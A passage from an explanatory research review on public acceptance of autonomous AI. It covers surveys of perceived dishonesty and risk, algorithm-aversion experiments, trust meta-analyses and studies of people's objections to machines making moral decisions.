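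The results differ when AI decides what happens to people. About four in ten participants ticked "dishonest" for AI that decides university admissions (42%), asylum cases (41%) or criminal sentences (39%). On the same assumption, removing the dishonesty from asylum decisions would raise their rating from 2.42 to 3.35. That 0.93-point gain is large on a seven-point scale, but the rating would still be slightly below the driverless car's 3.43. But a participant who ticked "dishonest" may have meant either that the AI would deceive applicants or that officials who hand such cases to a machine are dodging their duty. Better behaviour by the AI would address only the first concern.

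The word "risky" is just as vague. Someone who ticks it for an AI judge may fear that the machine will misread the evidence or that it will be biased against people like them. The coefficient for risk may therefore reflect some ethical doubt, which would support the ethical view.

### Jobs and control

Neither job loss nor loss of control is among the five qualities. If the pilot had tested them and found that they predicted nothing, that would be important, but the description of the pilot doesn't name the seven qualities that were dropped. Since those seven may not have included jobs or control, their absence from the final model is no evidence that they are unimportant.

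The list of uses gives a little evidence on jobs, because it included replacing a human worker when an AI does the job more efficiently. Participants gave this an average rating of 3.68, near the middle of the 100 uses and well above letting AI make hiring decisions without human review (2.73). They also thought it fairly beneficial (63%) and not especially risky (35%). People who tell pollsters that they fear for jobs apparently don't condemn every decision that eliminates a job.

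They do seem to object to the lost job, though. The organisational coefficients predict an acceptability of 4.05 for replacing the worker, 0.37 higher than the real figure, while the model's usual error for this group is only about 0.2. The gap would make sense if job loss put people off in a way that the five qualities miss. But a single use is weak evidence, and the model also overestimates acceptability by 0.30 for AI that monitors employees' productivity, which takes nobody's job. The missing factor could therefore be sympathy with workers in general.

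Of the five qualities, reduced accountability is the closest to a worry about control, though being able to hold someone responsible afterwards is different from being able to stop the system. Eriksson and colleagues describe reduced accountability as worry about the erosion of human responsibility and oversight. It predicts rejection when organisations use AI but has almost no effect for personal uses.

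Many of the descriptions specify that no human is involved, and these tend to score badly. No use appears both with and without human oversight, so the survey can't measure how much removing the human affects acceptance. The closest comparison is between two medical uses. Using AI "to make decisions about personal medical treatment options" averaged 3.73, while relying on it for medical advice "without input from a human healthcare professional" averaged 2.98. Participants preferred AI making decisions to AI giving advice with a professional explicitly excluded, even though deciding sounds like more power than advising.

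### Risk, benefit and little else

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in Germany to judge 71 short scenarios about the future of AI. Perceived risk and benefit accounted for most of the variation in how positively people viewed the scenarios, and benefit had a stronger effect than risk. Benefit also had the larger coefficient for personal uses in the American study.

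The method partly explains this result. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared Germany with China using 71 scenarios of this kind. Each participant rated a random 15 of them, giving a single answer on a six-point scale for each of several properties, including likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The properties did not include dishonesty or accountability. When a regression contains only risk and benefit, their estimated effects include those of any omitted factor that correlates with them. "Beneficial" is also so close in meaning to "valuable" that a strong link between the two answers is almost guaranteed.

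The scenarios also range widely, from AI that creates jobs to AI that acts on moral principles or perceives humans as a threat. Many describe outcomes that people might hope for or dread but couldn't choose to use. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which also put the 71 scenarios to AI experts, acknowledges that such brief imagined futures capture feelings more than considered judgements. The German results are good evidence that benefit matters, but they can't rule out that honesty matters too.

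### Does AI have the character for the job?

Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, came closer to testing perceived integrity. They surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six occupations: doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist. Participants first rated how far a good doctor, judge and so on should be warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative. They then rated how far AI, at its full potential, could have these traits. Finally, they rated their fear of AI in each occupation from 0 to 100.

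Dong and colleagues counted how many of eight traits each participant thought AI could have to at least the degree a job required. Someone who thinks AI could be intelligent, competent and determined enough to be a judge, but that it falls short on the other five traits, gives it a score of three. Each extra trait went with about one point less fear. Going from zero to eight would therefore lower a person's fear by only about eight points out of 100, and the score explained just 0.4% of the variance in individual fears.

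When Dong and colleagues averaged the answers for each occupation in each country, the same score explained 40% of the variance. Averaging 500 people's answers cancels out most individual differences in fear, as it did in the American study. Part of the 40% also comes from some occupations frightening people more than others in nearly every country. Once the model accounted for that, the share fell to 15%. The relationship did not run in the expected direction in China, Japan or Turkey, the three least fearful countries.

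Two further results fit poorly with the ethical view. People who thought more highly of AI's potential, across all eight traits, were no less afraid of it. People who demanded more of whoever does the job were more afraid, and how AI's potential compared with those demands predicted fear better still. The model also consistently underestimated fear of AI judges, which ranked first or second in all 20 countries. Fairness is the trait people most associate with judges, so if doubts about AI's fairness caused that fear, a model that includes fairness should have predicted more of it.

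The design can't settle the matter, because the score gives all eight traits equal weight. A gain in sincerity or fairness, which belong to perceived integrity, moves the score as much as a gain in competence or intelligence, which belong to perceived competence. Dong and colleagues also say that they did not control for anxiety about losing jobs, privacy concerns or fear of discrimination. A nurse who fears AI doctors, for example, may be worried about losing their own job.

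### Ethics and familiarity in one model

*Trust and ethics in AI* (Choung, David and Ross, 2022) reports an American survey from April 2021 that asked 525 people about products such as smart speakers and voice assistants. The analysis included ethics and familiarity in the same regression. The survey measured human-like trust, which covers benevolence and integrity and so resembles perceived integrity, and functionality trust, which covers competence. Participants also rated the importance of seven ethical requirements drawn up by an expert group for the European Commission.

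The correlations between some of these measures were as follows:

| | Human-like trust | Functionality trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government, corporations and big technology companies | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Familiarity (how often people use AI products) | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| General tendency to trust other people | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Importance of benefit to society and the environment | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Importance of accountability | 0.27 | 0.37 |
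| Importance of human agency and oversight | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Human-like trust is linked much more strongly to trust in institutions and to familiarity than to any ethical requirement. Choung and colleagues started their regression with age, gender, education and income. Adding trust in people and institutions explained a further 28% of the variance in human-like trust, and adding familiarity explained another 6%. In the last stage, the importance of societal and environmental well-being predicted human-like trust, while accountability and technical robustness predicted functionality trust. Accountability is an ethical requirement, so its link with trust in the product's competence is another sign that people do not separate ethics from competence.

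These figures are weaker evidence about ethical doubt than they appear, because participants rated how important it is for AI to be accountable, not whether they think it is. Two people who both consider accountability vital would give the same rating even if one thinks AI is accountable and the other thinks it isn't. All the correlations are positive, so people who demanded more of AI also tended to trust it more. They may assume that AI meets their demands, or they may pick high numbers on any scale.

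This regression also omits fear for jobs. None of these studies includes ethical doubt, fear for jobs, loss of control and unfamiliarity in a single model, so their coefficients can't rank the four. A registered experiment, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, would partly fill this gap. The plan is to measure eight concerns side by side, including accountability, human dignity and exploitation but not job loss, and to ask how acceptable autonomous AI is in ten kinds of decision.

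### Dislike first, reasons afterwards

All these studies measured worries and acceptance in the same sitting, so it is unclear which came first. Someone who already dislikes the idea of an AI judge may tick "dishonest" for that reason. This could easily have happened in the American survey, where participants ticked the qualities of 12 uses and then immediately rated how acceptable the same 12 were.

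Eriksson and colleagues devised a strict check for this problem. Suppose that 60% of opponents and 20% of supporters call a use dishonest, whatever the use is. A use with 80% opponents will then get a dishonesty score of 52%, and one with 20% opponents will get 28%. Dishonesty appears to predict rejection, although neither group sees one use as more dishonest than the other. The check gives opponents and supporters equal weight, so both uses score 40%. When all five qualities were recalculated in this way, the variance explained fell from 91.4% to 46.6%.

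Eriksson and colleagues think the true figure lies between the two. The lower one is probably too low. If some people support a use because they consider it honest, the check removes a real effect along with the false one. It also gives half the weight to very small groups. For example, not many of the 70 or so people who rated AI that launches nuclear weapons can have supported it. The two camps also largely agreed about which uses were more dishonest, with a correlation of 0.59, so the answers can't be only rationalisation. But the check doesn't rule out other explanations. People may find a use both dishonest and unacceptable because it sounds like the plot of a film, without either judgement causing the other.

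The survey's data on experience have the same weakness. People with more personal experience of AI found its uses more acceptable overall, with a correlation of 0.22, or about 5% of the variance between people. Those with more experience of a particular use generally considered it more beneficial and less dishonest, risky and unnatural. Statistically, the five qualities accounted for 44% of the link between experience and acceptance. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that experience may improve people's opinion of a use and so make them accept it, but people also avoid a use they consider dishonest, which would leave them with less experience of it. The measure of experience included a question about whether other people or organisations in the country do the same thing, so part of the link may come from people seeing the practice as normal.

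Other researchers have used perceived risk and benefit to predict concern about AI's ethical implications. For *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, Rahman, Babiker and colleagues (2026) surveyed 316 people in the United Kingdom and 323 in the Arab Gulf states in late 2023. Participants read about cleaning robots and smart cars with more or less autonomy. Perceived risk and ethical concern had correlations of between 0.46 and 0.67, but these are equally consistent with ethical concern making AI seem risky.

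On average, British participants rated their ethical concern at 3.05 out of 10 for a highly automated cleaning robot and 6.49 for a highly automated car. The scenarios differed in how much harm an error could do, but neither machine behaved less ethically than the other. So at least some of what people report as ethical concern seems to be fear of accidents, which a good safety record might relieve better than a record of honesty.

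## Does proof of performance, or a say in the result, reduce distrust of algorithms?

If fear of accidents explains much of the unease about autonomous AI, evidence that a system performs well should reduce that unease. Psychologists have tested a simple version of this idea by letting people choose whether an algorithm or a person makes a forecast that affects their pay. The algorithms are mostly statistical formulas, and the forecasts usually don't involve moral questions. The results therefore show how people react to a machine's competence when they have little reason to doubt its ethics, and whether having some control makes them more willing to use it.

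### Watching a good forecaster make mistakes

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that forecast outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that formulas predicted better than people. Experts who heard such results were sceptical. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people turn against an algorithm because they have seen it make mistakes.

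In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They had to predict how well real former students had done compared with their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and learned the true result each time. Others watched the model make 15 predictions, others saw both their own and the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then had to choose either the model's predictions or their own for all ten paid rounds. Each round earned them a dollar if the chosen prediction was within five percentiles of the truth.

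Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's predictions, compared with $1.38 by using their own. Yet those who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than those who had not. The result was the same when the task was to rank American states by their number of airline passengers, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. The table compares people who had seen both forecasters perform with people who had not seen the model perform.

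| Task | Alternative to the model | Participants | Drop in the share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Own forecasts | 361 | about 40 points |
| Business students | Another participant's forecasts | 354 | about 24 points |
| Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 410 | about 13 points |
| Airline passengers, repeated | Own forecasts | 1,036 | about 15 points |

(These drops are estimates from the published significance tests, on the assumption that roughly half of the people compared chose the model.)

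Across the five studies, the model's practice forecasts were more accurate than the human's for 83% of the people who saw both forecasters. The drop was smaller in the airline task, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, than in the student task, where they were 15 to 29% larger. A bigger advantage for the model may therefore reduce the drop, although the airline studies also used a different pool of participants and fewer practice rounds.

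Seeing mistakes lowered confidence in the model more than confidence in people. In the first study, the control group rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, and those who saw both forecasters rated it at 2.63. Confidence in their own forecasts hardly differed between the groups, at 2.70 and 2.66.

Part of this loss of confidence was reasonable. In the larger airline study, participants without any practice expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model got six right, and people got about two. Participants who had seen both forecasters gave lower estimates, 16 for the model and nine for themselves, but these were still too high. If they concluded that they would do better without the model, they were wrong. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

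Dietvorst and colleagues listed ethical objections among earlier explanations for algorithm aversion, but did not test them. People are unlikely to reject a forecast of airline traffic on ethical grounds, so they can turn against an algorithm for other reasons. Participants thought the model was better than people at weighing information consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes. They may therefore have rejected the model partly because they expected a person to improve after an error and the model not to.

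### Before the errors

Other experiments found a preference for algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to estimate a number, gave them advice and let them revise their estimate. Everyone doing the same task received identical advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were true because the advice was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

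The measure was how far people moved towards the advice. Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes the guess to 152. That person has moved nine of the 20 pounds between the first guess and the advice, or 45%.

| Task | Advice from an algorithm | Same advice from people |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
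| Predict a song's place in the charts | 37% | 21% |
| Predict how much one stranger would like another as a date | 38% | 26% |

In the photograph and dating tasks, people gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to the human advice (d = 0.42 and d = 0.44, respectively). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating task, with a cash prize to encourage accuracy. On average, the researchers expected the opposite, that people would give the algorithm's advice 14 percentage points less weight than the human advice.

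Many participants also preferred the algorithm when they had to hand over the decision instead of just taking advice. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and had 403 people choose, before seeing any forecasts, whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

This agrees with the aversion experiments more than the names suggest, because there too, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were about evenly split. People seem to start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see mistakes. That could make it harder to win acceptance with a public record of performance, because an honest record includes the failures.

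The gap between 88% and 66% suggests that some of what looks like distrust of machines is people's attachment to their own judgement. Making such judgements for a living seems to strengthen that attachment. When 70 American national security professionals received advice on forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date, they gave it little weight, whatever its source. Their forecasts after algorithmic advice were less accurate than those of members of the public who had received the same advice.

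Even the public used the algorithm less than they should have. In one experiment, participants read that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one person picked at random. They moved their own estimates 34% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 24% of the way towards the person's, so "appreciation" means only that they discounted the algorithm less. They would have done best to move all the way to the algorithm's estimate, because the average of 314 guesses is usually far more accurate than a single guess.

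### Dating advice and criminal files

Trust in algorithms also depends on the task. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. People trusted algorithms more with tasks that seemed objective, such as analysing data or giving directions, than with tasks that seemed to depend on intuition or personal opinion, such as hiring staff or recommending a romantic partner. In a test with real adverts, people were about equally likely to click on financial advice from an algorithm and from a person, but much less likely to click on dating advice from an algorithm than from a person.

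The participants who predicted a stranger's reaction to a date had preferred the algorithm's advice, which seems to contradict the advert test. But they were estimating a number for someone else, while the advert offered readers advice about their own love lives. The alternative to the algorithm was also a crowd of 48 strangers in the prediction task, rather than the human adviser in the advert.

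Castelo and colleagues also found that evidence of an algorithm's superiority is less convincing when the task seems subjective. Changing how they described the task or algorithms affected people's reliance on an algorithm without making it any more accurate. People relied more on an algorithm to recommend partners after reading that numerical analysis was useful for that purpose. In another experiment, people predicting a share index were less willing to rely on an algorithm if they had read that feelings drive share prices. The difference disappeared when they also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions.

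If people regard moral decisions as matters of feeling or opinion, proof that a machine makes such decisions well may persuade few of them. Proof may also persuade few people when a decision has serious consequences, even if it involves objective facts.

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 143 German students' willingness to use an algorithm depended on how serious the consequences were. Each student imagined running a business that offered one of six services, and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry it out. They knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. A card draw with these odds determined whether the service succeeded. The student received €4 if it did, so choosing the algorithm was worth €2.80 on average and choosing the experts €2.40.

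| Service | Average seriousness (0 to 10) | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading medical scans | 9.4 | 46% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 48% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 55% |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 7.9 | 39% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 25% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 24% |

Overall, 49% chose the experts for the three more serious services and 29% for the others. Filiz and colleagues had predicted the reverse, reasoning that people think harder about important decisions and would notice that the algorithm was better.

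The experiment helps to explain the Ipsos finding that comfort with AI falls as the stakes rise. Doubts about AI's competence could explain the survey result, but the students in the experiment knew the success rates and could see the cards. Some may still have carried doubts about real driverless cars into the imaginary business. Others may have cared who made the decision, and acting on that preference cost them only 40 cents. A wish to protect their customers doesn't fully explain their choice, since the human experts were more likely to fail.

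The sample is small, and the true gap between the serious and trivial services could plausibly be from about 5 to 36 percentage points. Filiz and colleagues also cite an earlier vignette experiment in which the seriousness of an algorithm's error made no difference to people's aversion. But its participants did not know that the algorithm was the better option, and their choice did not affect their pay.

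People might also leave serious decisions to a machine to avoid blame. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, asked 288 people in Germany to imagine evaluating software engineers for either promotion or dismissal. Respondents showed some tendency to hand dismissals to an algorithm more readily than promotions, but this depended heavily on whether they could test the algorithm first and how much they trusted human and machine forecasts. Overall, aversion to the algorithm outweighed the wish to avoid blame.

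### A say worth two percentiles

The early experiments on algorithm aversion made people use either all of a model's forecasts or none. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let participants adjust the forecasts slightly.

Participants predicted the percentiles that real high-school students had reached on a mathematics test. They knew that a statistical model's forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. They decided whether to use the model for 20 paid forecasts or rely entirely on their own. The researchers randomly varied how much participants could alter the model's forecasts. The table shows the share who chose the model.

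| Changes allowed | University laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | not tested | 68% |

(The laboratory study had 288 participants, some of them in a group that saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. The online study had 816.)

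With a limit of two percentiles, someone who thinks the model has underrated a student by 30 percentiles can correct only a fifteenth of that error. In the online study, the bonus fell by ten cents for every five percentiles of average error, so adjusting forecasts by up to two percentiles could change a participant's pay by ten cents at most. Under that limit, people changed the forecasts by an average of only 1.3 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but do not particularly want more. They did not test limits below two percentiles, so we don't know how small the limit could be before people reject the model again.

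These participants knew the model's average error but had not yet seen it make mistakes. In a further study, 818 people made ten forecasts each. The researchers assigned them to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to ten percentiles, or adjust them freely. Participants then learned the size of their errors and chose a method for ten more forecasts.

More than 80% of each group chose to keep using the model in some form, usually with adjustments. Among those who had been able to adjust its forecasts the first time, 30% now chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been made to use them unchanged. This suggests that having control for a time can make people more willing to give it up. But the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen their own mistakes and may have kept too high an opinion of their own forecasting, which could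 also explain the difference.

Having a limited say in the result made almost no difference to accuracy. In the second round, people who could adjust the model by up to ten percentiles had an average error of 17.9, about the same as those who used it unchanged (18.2). The average error was 20.3 for people who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgment. Participants had chosen their own method, so differences between the groups may explain some of these results.

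### Control compared with proof

The effect of control is large. If willingness follows a bell curve, the rise from 32% to 76% in the laboratory corresponds to a d of about 1.2, and the rise from 47% to about 70% online to 0.6. Watching the model outperform people made participants less likely to choose it. Together, these results are the best experimental support for the view that people want control more than proof. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, a 2024 review of the causes by Sunstein and Gaffe, lists a desire for agency first, though this does not show that it is the strongest cause.

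However, these experiments did not compare control with proof directly. In the adjustment experiments, everyone had the same information about the model's performance, and only the degree of control varied. That information was also unfavourable to the model, because participants learned that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles but not that their own would probably be worse. In the earlier experiments, people did see such comparisons, but they could not adjust the model. A direct test would need four groups: one with proof, one with control, one with both and one with neither.

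The effect of control does not seem to be specific to machines. In another experiment, 2,014 people chose between their own forecasts and those of either an algorithm or another person. Letting participants adjust the other forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the person from 21% to 41%. Both increases correspond to a d of about 0.6. People apparently dislike committing to anybody else's judgement, so control can make them more willing to use a machine without changing what they think of machines in particular.

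Control also changes what people are accepting. Most of these participants were not agreeing to autonomous AI, because a person reviewed every output. The two-percentile limit comes closest to autonomy, since it left the reviewer almost powerless. If people are nearly as happy with token control as with real control, companies could win acceptance by offering control that does not protect anyone, such as an override button that may reassure passengers but cannot prevent a crash.

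The participants also used the forecasts to earn money by predicting students' scores, while the students being predicted had no part in the experiment. Someone whose loan application an AI rejects will get little comfort from knowing that a bank employee could have adjusted the score by two points. They may want an explanation or an appeal, neither of which these experiments tested.

All the forecasting experiments predate ChatGPT, and most of their algorithms produced a single number. People who now use chatbots every day have seen AI make many mistakes and have often kept using it. The effects may well go in the same direction for these people, but the experiments are a poor guide to how large the effects are now.

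### Trust in robots and automation

Researchers who study robots and other automation usually measure trust rather than choice, and their meta-analyses are more encouraging about performance. An early one on robots combined 47 effects from 11 experimental studies and found an average effect on trust of d = 0.71, which would raise the share of people who trust a robot from 50% to about 76%. The robot's performance and its other attributes contributed most. In studies that only measured correlations, the average correlation was 0.26, or about 7% of the variance in trust.

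Good performance can raise trust in these studies yet disappoint people in the forecasting experiments because the two make different comparisons. Robot researchers often compare a machine that works well with one that works badly, and people unsurprisingly trust the better one more. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen a fairly good model at work with people who had seen nothing and imagined a better one. Improving a system should therefore raise trust in it, while publishing its record may lower trust among people who expected perfection. Publishing the record might raise trust among people who expected the system to be terrible, but participants in the forecasting experiments generally started with high expectations.

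*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* similarly suggests that the best way to build trust is to improve a robot's performance in situations where users are unsure how reliable it will be. This finding is tentative because only one of the paper's two statistical models gave a significant result.

Trust also depends on qualities other than performance. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended the research on robots to automation in general, using 164 comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16. Kaplan, Kessler and Brill later pooled data from 65 articles on trust in AI and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the setting all predicted trust, including the AI's reliability and how human it seemed. Some of the predictors had no bearing on how well the AI performed, so people may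 trust a system more without a better reason to.

Moral conduct is not one of the main categories in this research. The robot meta-analysis divides a robot's characteristics into performance and attributes, and Kaplan and colleagues do the same for AI. A study of a robot that lies to its user would have to go under one of these headings, grouped with studies of errors or appearance. The pooled figures are good evidence that competence affects trust, but they cannot be used to estimate how much honesty or fairness would add.

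## Do people object to machines making moral decisions even when the decisions are good?

Good conduct can lead people to accept autonomous AI only if they think a machine is eligible to make moral decisions. A neighbour may be a better judge of guilt than most juries, but few people would let that neighbour send anyone to prison. If people feel the same way about machines, they won't accept autonomous AI even if it always behaves ethically.

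Someone may object to a machine making moral decisions because they expect it to decide badly, or because they think the decisions aren't a machine's to make. Good decisions should overcome the first objection, but someone with the second can admit that the machine decides well and still object.

### The same operation, ordered by a doctor or a computer

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) tested for this objection in nine studies of Americans and Canadians. In most of them, participants read about a life-or-death decision made by either a person or a computer. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that this decision-maker was appropriate, should be the one to decide, and should be forbidden from deciding. The average of the three ratings, with the last one reversed, measures how permissible they found it for that decision-maker to decide.

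In one scenario, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. A new operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate.

| Decision | Result | Person decides | Machine decides | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a car does when lives are at stake | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
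| Whether to grant parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Whether to operate on Jason | He dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Whether to operate on Jason | He recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

Participants objected to the machine even when Jason recovered. They did give it credit for the result, since its rating was 0.80 points higher when he lived than when he died, compared with 0.62 for the doctor. But the computer that cured him scored about the same as the doctor whose decision killed him. (The two versions had different participants, and the one in which he dies also described the computer as lacking compassion, so this comparison is rough.)

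However, HealthComp took the same 5% risk in both versions, so its decision was equally good in each, and only luck made the results differ. The ratings therefore show that people still object after one good result, but not whether they would still object after a long record of sound decisions.

### Expertise, feeling and a doctor's final say

Bigman and Gray used the surgery scenario to test some ways of reducing the objection.

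| Change | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The computer advises and the doctor decides | 100 | 64 chose this, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the computer alone |
| The computer succeeds 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, and people choose between them | 201 | 72% chose the computer, compared with 7% when both succeeded 75% of the time |
| The computer succeeds 95% of the time instead of 75%, and people rate it on its own | 482, half of whom rated a doctor | No significant effect |
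| The computer has an expressive voice and says it has emotions | 240 | 2.43, compared with 2.29 for an expressionless computer (not significant) |

When the doctor and the computer were equally successful, 93% of participants chose the doctor. This could reflect only a faint preference for a human, since even that would settle a choice between equals. When the doctor's decisions turned out badly five times as often as the computer's (25% against 5%), 28% still chose the doctor. So about two-thirds of people seem to prefer a human but would give that up for a 20-percentage-point gain in success rate. Over a quarter would not, or did not believe the figures.

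For most people, then, the objection is not absolute. But the same success rate made little difference when participants rated a single decision-maker. They rated the computer with a 95% success rate at 2.63 and a doctor with a 75% success rate at 2.94. Everyone had read that doctors average 75%, so they could see the computer's advantage, but apparently few gave it much weight until they had to choose. A patient might face such a choice, but someone reading a news story about a hospital's new AI probably won't.

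"Success" in these experiments meant good outcomes, which depend on medical skill as well as moral judgement. We therefore can't infer from the 72% how much a record of purely ethical conduct would affect acceptance. The advisory role was popular, but it removes the autonomy people objected to.

### Machines that think but don't feel

Bigman and Gray attribute the objection partly to a belief that machines lack a complete mind. They distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel. In the parole study, participants rated a supercomputer's agency at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for a human committee. The gap in experience was much wider, with the supercomputer rated at 1.20 and the committee at 3.70.

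Controlling for these ratings shrank the gap in permissibility between the computer and the committee by about 60%. This is weak evidence that people object because the computer lacks a mind. Nearly everyone thinks that people can feel and computers can't, so the analysis can hardly separate the effect of feeling from the effects of other differences between them, such as the fact that courts can punish people but not computers.

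Another experiment avoided this problem by replacing the machine with a human officer. In it, 485 people rated Colonel Jones, who orders a risky missile strike. Describing him as poor at thinking lowered his rating from 3.27 to 2.71, and describing him as low in feeling lowered it from 3.24 to 2.76. So people do want moral decision-makers to be able to both think and feel.

Giving a machine apparent feelings would not necessarily help. The expressive voice raised HealthComp's rating for experience from 1.14 to only 1.95. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings unsettles people, which may have cancelled any benefit. A simpler explanation is that most participants didn't believe HealthComp had feelings.

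More recent opinions are similar, even though chatbots now talk fluently about emotions. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, 975 Americans rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including animals, objects and a corporation. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. A robot dog scored highest for feeling among the AI systems, but far below an ant.

Yet the same people considered a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, though less so than a corporation. An AI that plays the board game Diplomacy ranked highest among the AI systems for planning and self-control but relatively low for moral agency. People can evidently hold a machine responsible without believing that it has much of a mind, but being open to blame doesn't give a machine, or anyone else, the right to make moral decisions.

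### Suspicion of cold calculation

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, offer an explanation under which good conduct could do more to increase acceptance. They argue that people expect algorithms to maximise, which means choosing whatever action is likely to best achieve a fixed goal. Few people mind a blackjack program doing this to win money, but people object when the decision could harm someone or limit their rights, as when a driverless car has to put either its passengers or pedestrians first. People disagree about the right goal in such cases, and they consider some actions wrong however good the results.

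In experiments by two researchers at Chicago Booth, a business school, participants thought algorithms were more likely than people to maximise outcomes, and were less willing to accept algorithms in decisions they considered morally important. They also objected to human employees whom a company had trained to maximise outcomes, which suggests that people dislike the method, whoever uses it. Chicago Booth advises organisations to give a human the final say when a decision has a clear moral impact. But if the method is the problem, people might accept an AI that visibly kept to moral rules, even without a human in charge.

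Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, came close to testing this, although their AI only gave advice. They ran four experiments with a total of 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers, and a man must decide whether to smother his crying baby to save the others. A human or an AI adviser either recommended killing one person for the greater good or refused because killing is wrong. The human and the AI gave the same justifications word for word.

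Participants trusted the AI less than the human, by about 0.3 standard deviations in the second experiment, and blamed people more for following the AI's advice than the human's. Refusing to sacrifice anyone did not close the gap in trust. In dilemmas about killing, once the analysis accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, a refusal increased trust in the human more than trust in the AI, so suspicion of cold calculation explains only part of the gap.

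In another experiment, 377 people saw recommendations from four unnamed advisers and guessed which was most likely to be an AI. Almost half (48.5%) picked the one that always favoured killing one person to save more, about twice the 25% expected from random guessing.

Myers and Everett also found that people who agreed with an adviser's recommendation were more confident of agreeing with that adviser again if the adviser was human than if the adviser was an AI. Participants seem to have treated good advice from an AI as more of a fluke. The effect was small, but it appeared in both experiments that tested it. If people discount an AI's good decisions in this way, it will need a longer record than a person to earn the same trust.

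The distrust was limited, and participants tended to rate even the AI above the middle of the scale. Whether they agreed with the advice predicted their trust better than whether it came from a human. They also preferred consistent advisers, and trusted one who always refused to kill more than one who refused when killing would save five people but agreed when it would save 1,000. A developer could therefore make an AI more trusted by making it more rigid, even if its advice got worse.

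### Enforcing rules that people have made

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* reports that people are less reluctant to use AI for one moral job, checking that a company follows rules set by someone else. In the fifth and last experiment, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) asked 302 Americans about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. Half read that the company had adopted outside standards and needed someone to apply them, and the other half read that it had no standards and needed someone to define them. Participants used a slider to show whether they thought a human (0) or an AI (100) would produce more ethical outcomes.

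On a scale where 50 favours neither side, the average was 46.9 for applying the standards and 34.5 for defining them (d = 0.34). People were about evenly divided over who should apply the standards but clearly preferred that the human define them.

Participants then explained their answers in their own words. Among those who read about applying standards, 35% mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who read about defining them. The most common reason among those who read about defining standards, given by 52%, was that moral questions are too emotional, subjective or complex to answer without a human.

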